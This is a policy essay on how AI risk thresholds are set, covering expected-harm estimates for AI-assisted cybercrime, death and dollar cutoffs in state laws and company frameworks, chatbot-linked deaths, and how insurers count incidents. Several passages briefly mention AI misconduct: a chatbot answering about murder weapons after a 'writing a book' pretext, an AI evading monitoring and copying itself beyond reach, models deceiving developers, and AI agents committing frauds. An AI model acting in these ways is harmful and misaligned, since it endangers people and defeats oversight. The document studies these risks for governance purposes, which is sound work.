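Rough probability estimates can be good enough to compare risks. Suppose a developer can afford to guard against only one of two attacks. The first would kill 200 people and has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year. The second would kill 2,000 and has a 1-in-50,000 chance. Both death tolls are far above a cutoff of 50, and the second attack looks worse on severity alone. But the first amounts to 4 expected deaths a year and the second to 0.04. Even if one of the probabilities is wrong by a factor of ten, the money is still better spent on guarding against the first attack.

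Leaving out the probability also hides a judgement the developer makes anyway. Suppose the developer declines to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a $1 billion attack. On cost alone, that makes sense only if the chance of the attack is below 2%. The developer has in effect assumed that it is, but outsiders can't see or challenge the assumption.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability test score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it includes neither an amount of harm nor a likelihood. The paper compares five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and finds that all of them combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for everything else. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is one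 such guarantee. AI developers can offer few of these guarantees because they build models by training them and can't fully explain how the models work. AI therefore depends more on probability estimates than older industries do, although its estimates are worse.

### Letting rough estimates inform capability thresholds

The compromise that Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 takes this difficulty into account. A developer would use a limit on risk to choose its capability thresholds, but its risk estimates would inform decisions without determining them. It could keep a threshold that the estimates suggest is too loose if it had good reason to distrust them, or if the capability was very beneficial. A high estimate could require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, or to let outsiders run further tests, without necessarily blocking a release.

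As in aviation, a limit set in advance is harder to loosen later, but a company can still ignore a limit that only "informs" its decisions. Requiring the company to publish its reasons each time it does so would help and take little effort.

The compromise also requires working out how much harm each AI ability leads to. Hardly anyone had tried to quantify this in 2024, but several groups have since.

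### Building an estimate step by step

The most developed method comes from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' frameworks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks would produce 560 combinations, so they keep only the plausible and important ones. They then break each scenario into steps and estimate the probability that each step succeeds if the previous ones have.

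In an invented ransomware scenario, 100 criminal gangs each try 20 times a year to lock a company's files and demand payment. A successful attack costs the victim $500,000.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 100 × 30 = 3,000 |
| Chance of breaking in | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then causing damage | 50% | 50% |
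| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $225 million |

If attackers can complete a step in either of two ways, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one works. If the two ways have independent 30% and 20% chances of working, the combined chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

The estimates without AI come from crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers use a published set of test tasks ranked by difficulty and ask experts what each probability would be if criminals had a model that could do every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts'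 ranges and recalculates the total harm, which produces a range of totals.

The researchers tested the reviewing process once, by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for a world without AI, where experts have experience to draw on.

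*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. These nine assessed only ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, because that one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

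The simulated experts' probabilities for the ransomware scenario were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The models estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, but the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

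These results suggest that better evidence would help most in estimating how many people would try a given step and how much damage they would do. Experts come fairly close to agreeing on whether the step would succeed, but they disagree much more about those two estimates. Insurers and the police have records of both attempts and damage.

Two other problems are harder to fix. First, Cybench, one of the two sets of test tasks, soon became outdated. The best model in the 2025 study could complete 55% of it, but by July 2026 top scores were around 93%, and Anterola and colleagues had rejected it as too easy. Second, the method estimates the average loss and probably understates risks in which a few enormous losses dominate. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is $1.1 million, which is a poor guide to the chance of another billion-dollar attack. Murray, Barrett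 and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately, and these extremes matter most when estimating the probability that harm will exceed a severity threshold.

### A dollar figure for AI-assisted cybercrime

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the same approach to compare companies' thresholds. They applied their formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to ten kinds of cybercrime and set the total without AI at $500 billion a year. That figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined victim surveys with worldwide spending on security and gave a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, but most victims never report.

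They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public service. For ransomware against large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million per success, or $100 billion. They assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten kinds of crime, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the figure in the California and New York laws:

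$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

To keep the extra harm under $1 billion a year, a developer would therefore have to cut it to about 1.5% of what public access would cause. The 1.5% applies to criminals' effective use of the model, so the developer could still serve many customers if it vetted them well enough.

Most of the inputs are guesses, as the paper openly acknowledges.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
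|---|---|---|
| Yearly cybercrime without AI | $500 billion | Outside estimate, uncertain by a factor of ten |
| Division among ten kinds of crime | For example, $80 billion for phishing and account theft | Guess, adjusted so that the parts add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the crime | Guess |
| Success rate of AI-assisted attacks on large companies | 60% | Mythos Preview's six completions in ten simulated attacks |
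| Success rate of other AI-assisted attacks | 0.1% to 30% | Guess |
| Exposure if only vetted customers have access | 0.1% to 9% of public access | Guess |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | None | Simplifying assumption |

The 1.5% is therefore only illustrative. It would be about 7% with a baseline of $100 billion and about 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion. The conclusion that vetted access would be safe enough, with only $320 million of extra harm, depends almost entirely on guesses about how well vetting works.

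The claim that public access would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm is much more robust. Even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion. With the central baseline, the guesses about extra attempts would have to be 68 times too high before the total fell below $1 billion. The estimate is also conservative in one respect, because it counts only additional attacks. Raising the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60% would add another $20 billion.

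However, passing $1 billion is a poor test of a model when the baseline is $500 billion. On these figures, phishing and account theft cost $80 billion a year without AI, so email would probably pass $1 billion many times over. The laws' $1 billion threshold also applies to a single incident, whereas nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from small frauds and other low-skill crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a reference point.

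The total also depends little on what the model can do. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion. Multiplying the chances of the individual steps gives a success rate of 8.4% rather than 60%, and the paper does not explain the sevenfold difference. Using the lower rate would reduce the estimated extra harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

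For these reasons, the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack even once in a fixed number of trials, with a fixed computing budget. The number of trials matters because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of ten trials. This is a capability threshold, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended, but the risk estimate was used more to explain why hacking ability matters than to set the threshold.

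### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons but did not calculate a total. In cybercrime, people can correct a bad estimate because they can observe how many attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is nothing to check any of these three estimates against.

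Tests of AI models don't settle the matter either, because the results differ by stage. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts. But in Anthropic's trials of planning the whole process, people scored 1.82 times as high with help from one model and 1.97 times as high with a later one, and the next model was judged slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise. A 2024 RAND study of older models found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

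The overall chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage, so AI could raise it most by helping with the stages least likely to succeed. If planning already succeeds half the time, perfect advice on planning can only double the overall chance. If a laboratory stage succeeds once in 100 attempts, help with that stage could raise the overall chance up to a hundredfold. Researchers have measured how much AI helps attackers get information much better than how much it helps with laboratory work and delivery, and automated laboratories may be making the physical stages easier. An attacker may also have several ways to complete some stages, so multiplying the chances for a single route can understate the overall chance.

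No broad panel of experts has yet produced estimates for each stage using a method others can repeat. Such a panel could narrow the disagreement, but there would still be no record of attacks to check its estimates against.

### Per model, per user or per year

A limit on AI risk would also need a unit of exposure, like aviation's flight hour or the nuclear industry's reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, which suits companies' planning, but they note that developing a biological weapon could take several years and might fall outside that period. The geographic scope is simpler to define. American nuclear regulators assess societal risk to people within 50 miles of a plant, while harm from AI could occur anywhere.

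An annual limit on the probability of harm has to specify what it applies to. If it applied to each model, a company could release 20 slightly different models and get 20 times the allowance. If it applied to each user, the total allowed risk would grow with the number of customers. Even one chance in a trillion per user per year becomes 1 in 1,000 per year for a service with a billion users. The average user is also a poor guide to a danger that comes from a handful of malicious users. Nobody can count the users of a model that its developer has released for anyone to download and copy.

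The most sensible unit is probably everything a developer has made available, measured over a year, with all its models counted together so that a company can't multiply its allowance by renaming products.

The limit should also depend on how many dangers it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. By the same logic, a limit on AI-assisted cyberattacks alone should be stricter than one that also covers biological weapons and loss of control.

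### Total risk or added risk

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the risk that AI adds, known as marginal risk. Cybercrime, for example, existed before AI, and it would be unreasonable to blame a developer for all of it. They would express marginal risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, the marginal risk is the same as the total risk.

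Choosing the baseline for comparison is the difficult part. Suppose cybercrime would cost $500 billion without AI, existing models have raised it to $560 billion, and a new model would raise it to $565 billion. Compared with the current level, the new model adds $5 billion. If ten companies each release such a model in turn, each can truthfully report adding only $5 billion, while the total rises by $50 billion. Including the models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

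A fixed comparison, such as the world without AI that Anterola and colleagues use, prevents this gradual increase. But that world gets harder to imagine every year, as both criminals and the people who defend against them come to rely on AI. Regulators would also have to divide responsibility for the total among companies whose models criminals use interchangeably.

### Asking insurers to cost imaginary disasters

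Insurers face the same shortage of data on terrorism, but every year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks them to estimate what it would cost. Since 2017, insurers that earn at least $10 million in the relevant premiums have had to answer. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud provider, whose service returns within a week. Insurers calculate the total loss and how much of it they and the government would pay. The loss in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. The response rate is at least 90%. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

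Much of this expertise would carry over to AI, because a long blackout does similar damage whatever caused it. Writing the scenarios might suggest precautions, and it would push officials to imagine disasters that haven't happened, which addresses the problem *Dark Speculation* identified. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the weight given to the least plausible fears. They concede that AI disasters could be global and set off further disasters, on a scale the terrorism exercise has never dealt with.

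But insurers in this exercise estimate only the amount of harm, not its probability, because the Treasury tells them to assume that the attack has happened. A $240 billion disaster has an expected cost of $240 million a year if it happens once in 1,000 years, and $24 million if it happens once in 10,000. No one has been able to check the insurers' answers either, because the Treasury has never certified a real attack. The government could also ask insurers for a probability. Hundreds of firms answer every year, so it would at least learn how much they disagree.

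### A record of forecasts

Studies so far have mostly measured whether experts agree with one another, but experts can agree and still be wrong. To test whether the estimates are accurate, forecasters would have to publish them in advance and compare them with what happened.

Total losses are a crude test of a model's predictions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly statistics showed no effect, that would be strong evidence against the model. A smaller error could easily go unnoticed. For example, Anterola and colleagues calculate an extra $67.9 billion, which is only 14% of their baseline, and that baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten.

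Narrower forecasts would be more revealing. Before a new model's release, forecasters could predict the number of ransomware claims from small businesses over the next 12 months, the average claim, and the share of attempted break-ins that succeed. About nine in ten results should fall within the ranges they give with 90% confidence. Their forecasts should also be more accurate than assuming that last year's trend will continue. Developers should forecast the same quantities as independent forecasters, so that regulators can see whether the companies' estimates are consistently too low. The incident reports that new AI laws require could provide some of the data.

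If independent forecasters did well at this over several years and several generations of models, regulators would have good reason to use their estimates in setting limits for cybercrime. But no such record could directly confirm a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3 a year. For biological weapons, forecasters could instead predict the results of controlled trials, such as how many untrained people complete a harmless laboratory procedure with a new model's help. Success would justify some trust in their estimates for the individual steps of a scenario, but not in the list of scenarios, which could still omit the one that happens. If forecasters can't predict even ransomware losses, despite plentiful data, legislators would be right to keep probabilities of AI catastrophe out of the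 law.

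## How many deaths or dollars should count as catastrophic for AI

If AI laws leave out probability, their severity thresholds matter a great deal. Thresholds now in use range from one death to thousands, and from $5 million to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From one death to thousands

The table again uses 2,000 people or $200 billion as the assumed lower bound of OpenAI's definition. The fourth column shows the dollar amount divided by the number of people.

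| Cutoff | People | Money | Money per person | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military, Catastrophic | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million | The hazard usually ranks higher, and a more senior official may have to accept it |
| FAA, catastrophic | 2 deaths | None | | The failure must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours |
| Price-Anderson Act | 5 deaths or hospital cases | $5 million | $1 million | Nuclear operators give up most legal defences |
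| Dutch line, lowest point | 10 deaths | None | | Until 2024, authorities had to justify exceeding a set frequency |
| HSE | 50 deaths | None | | HSE calls the risk intolerable above a set frequency |
| State AI laws | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | $20 million | Large developers must plan for the risk |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | $10 million | The company's misuse rules apply |
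| Google DeepMind's outside reviewers | Over 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | $10 million | The harm counts as severe |
| OpenAI | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million | The company may track the risk and add safeguards |
| PCS, United States | None | $25 million | | Insurers get a numbered catastrophe |
| US terrorism backstop | None | $200 million | | Federal payments can begin |

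The thresholds differ partly because crossing them has different consequences. The military's categories mostly rank hazards, while failing HSE's criterion can put a plant's future in doubt. But this doesn't explain the 50-death threshold in the state AI laws, which mainly require companies to write, publish and follow a plan. Compared with the practice in older industries, 50 deaths is a high threshold for requiring a plan.

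The number of people one system can reach better explains why AI thresholds are high. An airliner crash kills a few hundred people, while an engineered pandemic could kill millions. If the top class began at one death, it would include both that pandemic and a fatal accident with a warehouse robot. That is a good reason to have a high threshold, but not to omit a lower one, because a model with a billion users also has far more chances to contribute to a single death.

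### The dollar value of a death

Any cutoff that pairs deaths with dollars implies an exchange rate between the two, which can be compared with an official rate that US regulators use, the value of a statistical life. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (US Department of Transportation, 2021) bases this value on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $14.2 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die.

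The military set its $10 million limit in 2012, when the transport figure was $9.1 million, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013). The Department of Defense raised its limit because its projects had grown more expensive, so the two figures may be close by coincidence. It has not changed the limit since, while the transport figure has risen by more than half.

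| Cutoff | Its deaths, at $14.2 million each | Its money figure | Money figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | $14.2 million | $10 million | 0.7 |
| State AI laws | $710 million | $1 billion | 1.4 |
| xAI | $1.42 billion | $1 billion | 0.7 |
| OpenAI | $28.4 billion | $200 billion | 7 |

The last column shows whether the death or dollar threshold is harder to reach. Under OpenAI's definition, the dollar threshold is harder to reach by a factor of seven. A cyberattack that did $150 billion of damage and killed nobody would not count as severe harm, though at the transport department's rate that damage equals more than 10,000 deaths. The wording may explain some of this gap. OpenAI counts all "economic damage", including business lost in a long blackout, while the state laws count only damage to property or its loss, so one would expect OpenAI's dollar figure to be larger.

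The ratio doesn't measure how much anyone cares about human life. OpenAI has the highest implied value per death, but its cutoff also requires the most deaths. Legislators don't seem to have been pricing lives either. New York's law as first signed required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and the amending text published by the New York State Senate changed this to "more than fifty". California had already made the same change. Drafters in both states kept the $1 billion threshold, so the implied value of a casualty doubled from $10 million to $20 million. The state laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the transport figure is only for deaths.

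The comparison does show a flaw in joining the two halves of the state cutoff with "or", because the cutoff can exclude an attack that does more total harm than one it includes. Suppose a cyberattack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At $14.2 million a death, the total harm is nearly $1.5 billion, but the attack meets neither half of the cutoff. An attack that kills 51 people and destroys no property qualifies with a total of $724 million. A formula that added deaths and dollars would fix this, but legislators would have to write a dollar value for a life into the statute, which they are understandably reluctant to do.

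### Why OpenAI set a high bar, and how little the number changed

A high cutoff helps a safety team focus. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this kind of reason for starting at thousands of casualties, saying that the worst risks should "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

California's law covers companies based on their computing power and revenue, and Brookings estimates that only about five to eight qualify. Lowering the harm threshold from 50 people to 10 would give those companies more risks to plan for without adding any companies. This weakens the argument that a high harm threshold spares small companies.

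OpenAI added a second threshold in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. The new framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property loss in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Although the new line is far lower than the old one, it does not seem to commit OpenAI to acting on weaker abilities in hacking or biological weapons. The new framework's two highest levels of ability in these areas are almost word for word the same as the old framework's. Under both frameworks, for example, a model reaches the lower of these two levels if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

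The choice between 50 deaths and 2,000 seems to have had little effect on when OpenAI adds safeguards. One plausible explanation is that AI capabilities increase in steps too coarse for the number to matter, since a novice with a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000. Another is that OpenAI kept its existing capability levels and attached the legal figure to them. The number matters more for legal duties, where a lawyer can hold a company to it.

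### Deaths linked to chatbots

News reports and lawsuits have linked roughly 40 deaths to chatbots since 2023, sometimes loosely. The deadliest single case killed eight people, well below a cutoff of 50. Many of the deaths were suicides. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In response to an earlier suit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed the user more than 100 times to seek help.

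California's frontier AI law does very little about such deaths. They are too few to meet its definition of catastrophic risk, and a suicide after months of conversation probably isn't a "critical safety incident" either, because it doesn't fit well into any of the categories that term covers. In AGORA's copy of the law, those categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model, injuries after a developer loses control of one, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

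Defenders of the high cutoff can answer that other laws should handle these cases. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that some states were considering separate bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Separate laws make some sense because these harms need different safeguards from those for weapons. For example, requiring a chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line will not stop anyone from making nerve gas.

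Some of the small cases, however, involve failures that could also matter in a large one. In Wales in 2025, a teenager who went on to kill his mother asked DeepSeek's chatbot about murder weapons. It refused at first but answered after he said he was writing a book about serial killers. Someone seeking help with a weapon of mass destruction could try the same trick.

In February 2026 a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. OpenAI later changed its guidelines on when to contact police. The same procedure would have to work if a user were planning to kill thousands, but a company that studied only harms above 50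 deaths would have had no reason to examine how the procedure failed in this case.

The argument from warning signs is strong, but it doesn't support every use of a one-death threshold. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 90,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A regulator can't attribute each of these deaths to the chatbot, and a rule that halted a model after any death linked to it would halt every popular model permanently. One death is a reasonable threshold for requiring an investigation where there is evidence that the model contributed.

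The AI laws' cutoff deals only with mass death, whereas the precedent from mature industries also covers the risk to individuals. HSE has always had separate limits to protect each individual alongside its 50-death limit. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Chauncey Starr took a similar view in his work on nuclear risk. He held that democracies weigh both the risk to individuals and the risk of mass death, while autocracies and militaries give too much weight to the second.

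### Several classes with different duties

A graded scale would avoid the need to choose a single number. California's law is already partly graded, with separate thresholds for planning and reporting. A developer must also report some deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, and the usual reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

OpenAI grades models by their abilities instead of by harm. A model at its "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for hacking, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. OpenAI released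 the model the same day. If there had been a single cutoff that meant "stop", OpenAI would have had a strong reason to argue that Astra fell just short of it.

A fuller scale for AI could use cutoffs that already exist. The duties here are only an illustration.

| Harm in one incident | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| None, but a safeguard failed in a way that could have led to a death | Record the failure and warn other developers |
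| One death or $10 million | Investigate and report |
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Plan for it in advance and pay for an outside audit |
| Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Obtain outside approval of the safeguards before release |

The steps from 1 to 50 to 2,000 deaths are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale. Duties at the lower thresholds apply after an incident, when people can learn from it, but duties at the upper thresholds have to apply beforehand because nobody should wait for the first case before acting.

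The lower classes would need better data than is now available for AI. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that the number of incidents depends on how dangerous each use is, how many uses there are, and how readily people report problems. If reported chatbot deaths and chatbot use both double in a year, each use may be no more dangerous than before.

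Self-driving cars are the exception because companies testing them in California must report collisions, and the state also has records of miles driven, so analysts can calculate a collision rate per mile. A public database built mostly on news stories is a poor substitute, since it held 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years and its reports lagged by 170 days on average. For chatbots, the equivalent of miles driven might be hours of conversation, broken down by users' age and topic, but only the chatbot companies have those figures.

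Abraham and colleagues also propose grading the trend in cases. Their six phases run from no known cases, through rapid growth without effective controls, to rare cases under good control, and each calls for a different response. They found that statistical models could not assign the phases reliably, so they would leave that to expert panels. The phases suit fraud and chatbot deaths, which happen often enough to show a trend. An AI-assisted pandemic would stay in the first phase until it began, so thresholds for the most severe harms would still have to be based on what AI models can do.

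### Elections and loss of control

Some harms, such as the decay of democratic norms, can't be measured in deaths or dollars. Raman and colleagues warn that frameworks built around weapons and hacking let companies avoid responsibility for slower damage to society. They recommend adding qualitative assessments for harms that numbers don't capture well.

OpenAI's handling of election harm shows how a measurement rule can exclude such a risk from a safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI removed political manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The framework tracks a risk most closely only if it is measurable and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Either requirement would be hard to meet for a gradual loss of trust in elections. The 2026 framework restores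 manipulation as a category, but it is the only one of the four without levels. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI has a point, because a test of a model's persuasiveness can't show what happens in an election, and nobody can count the votes that false messages move. If the messages move 20,000 votes from one candidate to another, they reverse a result with a margin of 30,000 but not one with a margin of a million.

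The older scales can also grade harm without counting deaths or dollars. The US military, for example, rates significant environmental damage as Catastrophic if it is irreversible and Critical if it is reversible. By analogy, a false rumour that officials correct before polling day would rank below one that puts the wrong candidate in office. But someone has to judge whether a harm is reversible, and a government could use that power against its opponents' speech. It therefore seems safer for election harm to trigger only mild duties, such as publishing what the company found, than to let an official block a model.

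Aviation's method suits loss of control better. The FAA classifies many failures by how much they reduce safety margins and how much harder they make the crew's job, even if nobody is hurt. A regulator could grade an AI system's escape from control similarly, by whether the developer noticed, how long it took to shut the system down, and whether copies remained beyond the developer's reach. OpenAI's levels for loss of control, most of which it also calls exploratory, describe what a model could do, up to evading control so well that monitoring can't reliably detect it. Grading actual incidents by how much control the developer still had would give it something to report before anyone died.

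## Whether the harm must come from a single event

A severity cutoff also needs a rule about which harms to add together. California's SB 53 counts only harm "arising from a single incident", and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words. Suppose AI models, acting on their own, commit a thousand frauds in a year and take $2 million from each victim. The total is $2 billion, twice SB 53's $1 billion cutoff, but each fraud alone falls far below it.

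The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" but not an "incident". A lawyer could therefore argue that the thousand frauds were one incident if they all came from the same flaw in a model. A court might well reject this argument, because legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft.

New York copied its single-incident condition from California. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that passed in June 2025 covered at least $1 billion of damages "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model, so many small harms could have added up to the threshold. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor then proposed replacing the bill's text with California's, almost word for word.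 Legislators won back some stronger provisions, but the single-incident condition stayed.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unsolved the problem of deciding when one AI incident ends and whether repeats of a failure count as one incident or many. The EU's AI Act doesn't define "incident", but the gap matters less there because a single death is enough to make an incident "serious". The gap matters more with a higher threshold, because whether the threshold is met can depend on which harms are counted together.

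### How insurers count events

Insurers have argued about this for much longer, since many of their contracts set a deductible and a limit for each "occurrence". Splitting a loss into several occurrences can benefit either the customer or the insurer. Under a policy with a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit per occurrence, a customer who has two fires that cost $8 million each receives $14 million if the fires are separate occurrences and $10 million if they are one. A customer who has twenty break-ins that cost $900,000 each receives nothing if they are separate and $10 million if they are one.

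Reinsurance contracts for natural disasters often include an hours clause, which treats all the damage that one storm or flood does within a set number of consecutive hours as a single event. Common periods are 72 hours for windstorms and 168 for floods. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts, but periods can't overlap.

Suppose a storm costs an insurer $20 million a day for five days, and its reinsurer pays for losses above $50 million in a single event. Under a 72-hour clause, three days form one event of $60 million, so the reinsurer pays $10 million. The other two days form a second event of $40 million, which is below the $50 million threshold. Under a 120-hour clause, the whole storm is one event of $100 million, so the reinsurer pays $50 million.

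An hours clause is fairly easy to apply because the parties mostly need the dates of the losses. But it suits disasters that last days, whereas criminals may exploit a flaw in an AI model for months.

### Two planes and $3.5 billion

A famous dispute over how to count occurrences followed the September 2001 attacks. Silverstein Properties had taken a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center and, that July, had insured it with about two dozen companies for roughly $3.5 billion per occurrence. The loss far exceeded that amount, and if the two plane crashes counted as two occurrences, Silverstein could recover up to $7 billion, according to the 2003 appeal ruling in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (OpenJurist).

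Silverstein's lawyers argued that New York courts look to the immediate physical cause of a loss, not to a remote "cause of causes", as Insurance Journal's *Silverstein Files Appeal Briefs Forming Right to Recover Two Occurrences* (2003) reported. On that view, each plane was a separate cause. PropertyCasualty360's *Was WTC Loss Just One Occurrence?* (2002) supported this with an earlier case in which a court treated three shotgun blasts in under two minutes as separate causes. The insurers could answer that both crashes were part of one plan.

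The answer depended on which draft policy each insurer had accepted, because only one of the many insurers had issued a final policy by September 11. The broker's draft defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", regardless of time or area. The appeals court held that two hijacked planes striking sixteen minutes apart, as part of one coordinated plan, plainly met that definition. That ruling settled the question for three insurers, which carried only $112 million of the cover, or about 3%, according to *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003).

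Travelers had insisted on its own form, which left "occurrence" undefined. The court found the word ambiguous and said a jury would have to decide what the parties had meant. Before the attacks, the broker had listed more than 76 differences between the two forms for negotiation, but not the missing definition. In 2004, juries found that most of the insurers they considered had accepted the broker's definition, but that for a minority the attacks were two occurrences. The two-occurrence finding was worth up to about $1 billion more to Silverstein.

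So the same morning was one event under some contracts and two under others. Legislators who leave "incident" undefined risk the same dispute after an AI disaster, and a shared cause might not be enough for a court to count the harms as one incident. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a case that began when a truck's dump box hit an overpass and broke loose. The court counted three accidents, although they were related and close together in time. It was interpreting an insurance policy, so a court reading an AI law could decide otherwise.

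### Yearly totals and shared causes

Under the American terrorism insurance law, an attack must meet a $5 million minimum in insurers' losses to be certified, and federal money can be released only if the year's certified attacks together pass $200 million. Fifty attacks that cost insurers $6 million each would total $300 million and could qualify. No federal money would be released for a hundred unrelated attacks at $4 million each, even though they total $400 million, because none is large enough to certify. A similar minimum in an AI law would exclude petty fraud, but also a flaw that does a little damage in many places.

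Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, several smaller incidents can count as one major incident. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires that they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. That test, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 8*, generally requires an effect on critical services and a breach of at least two thresholds, such as costs above €100,000 or more than 10% of users affected.

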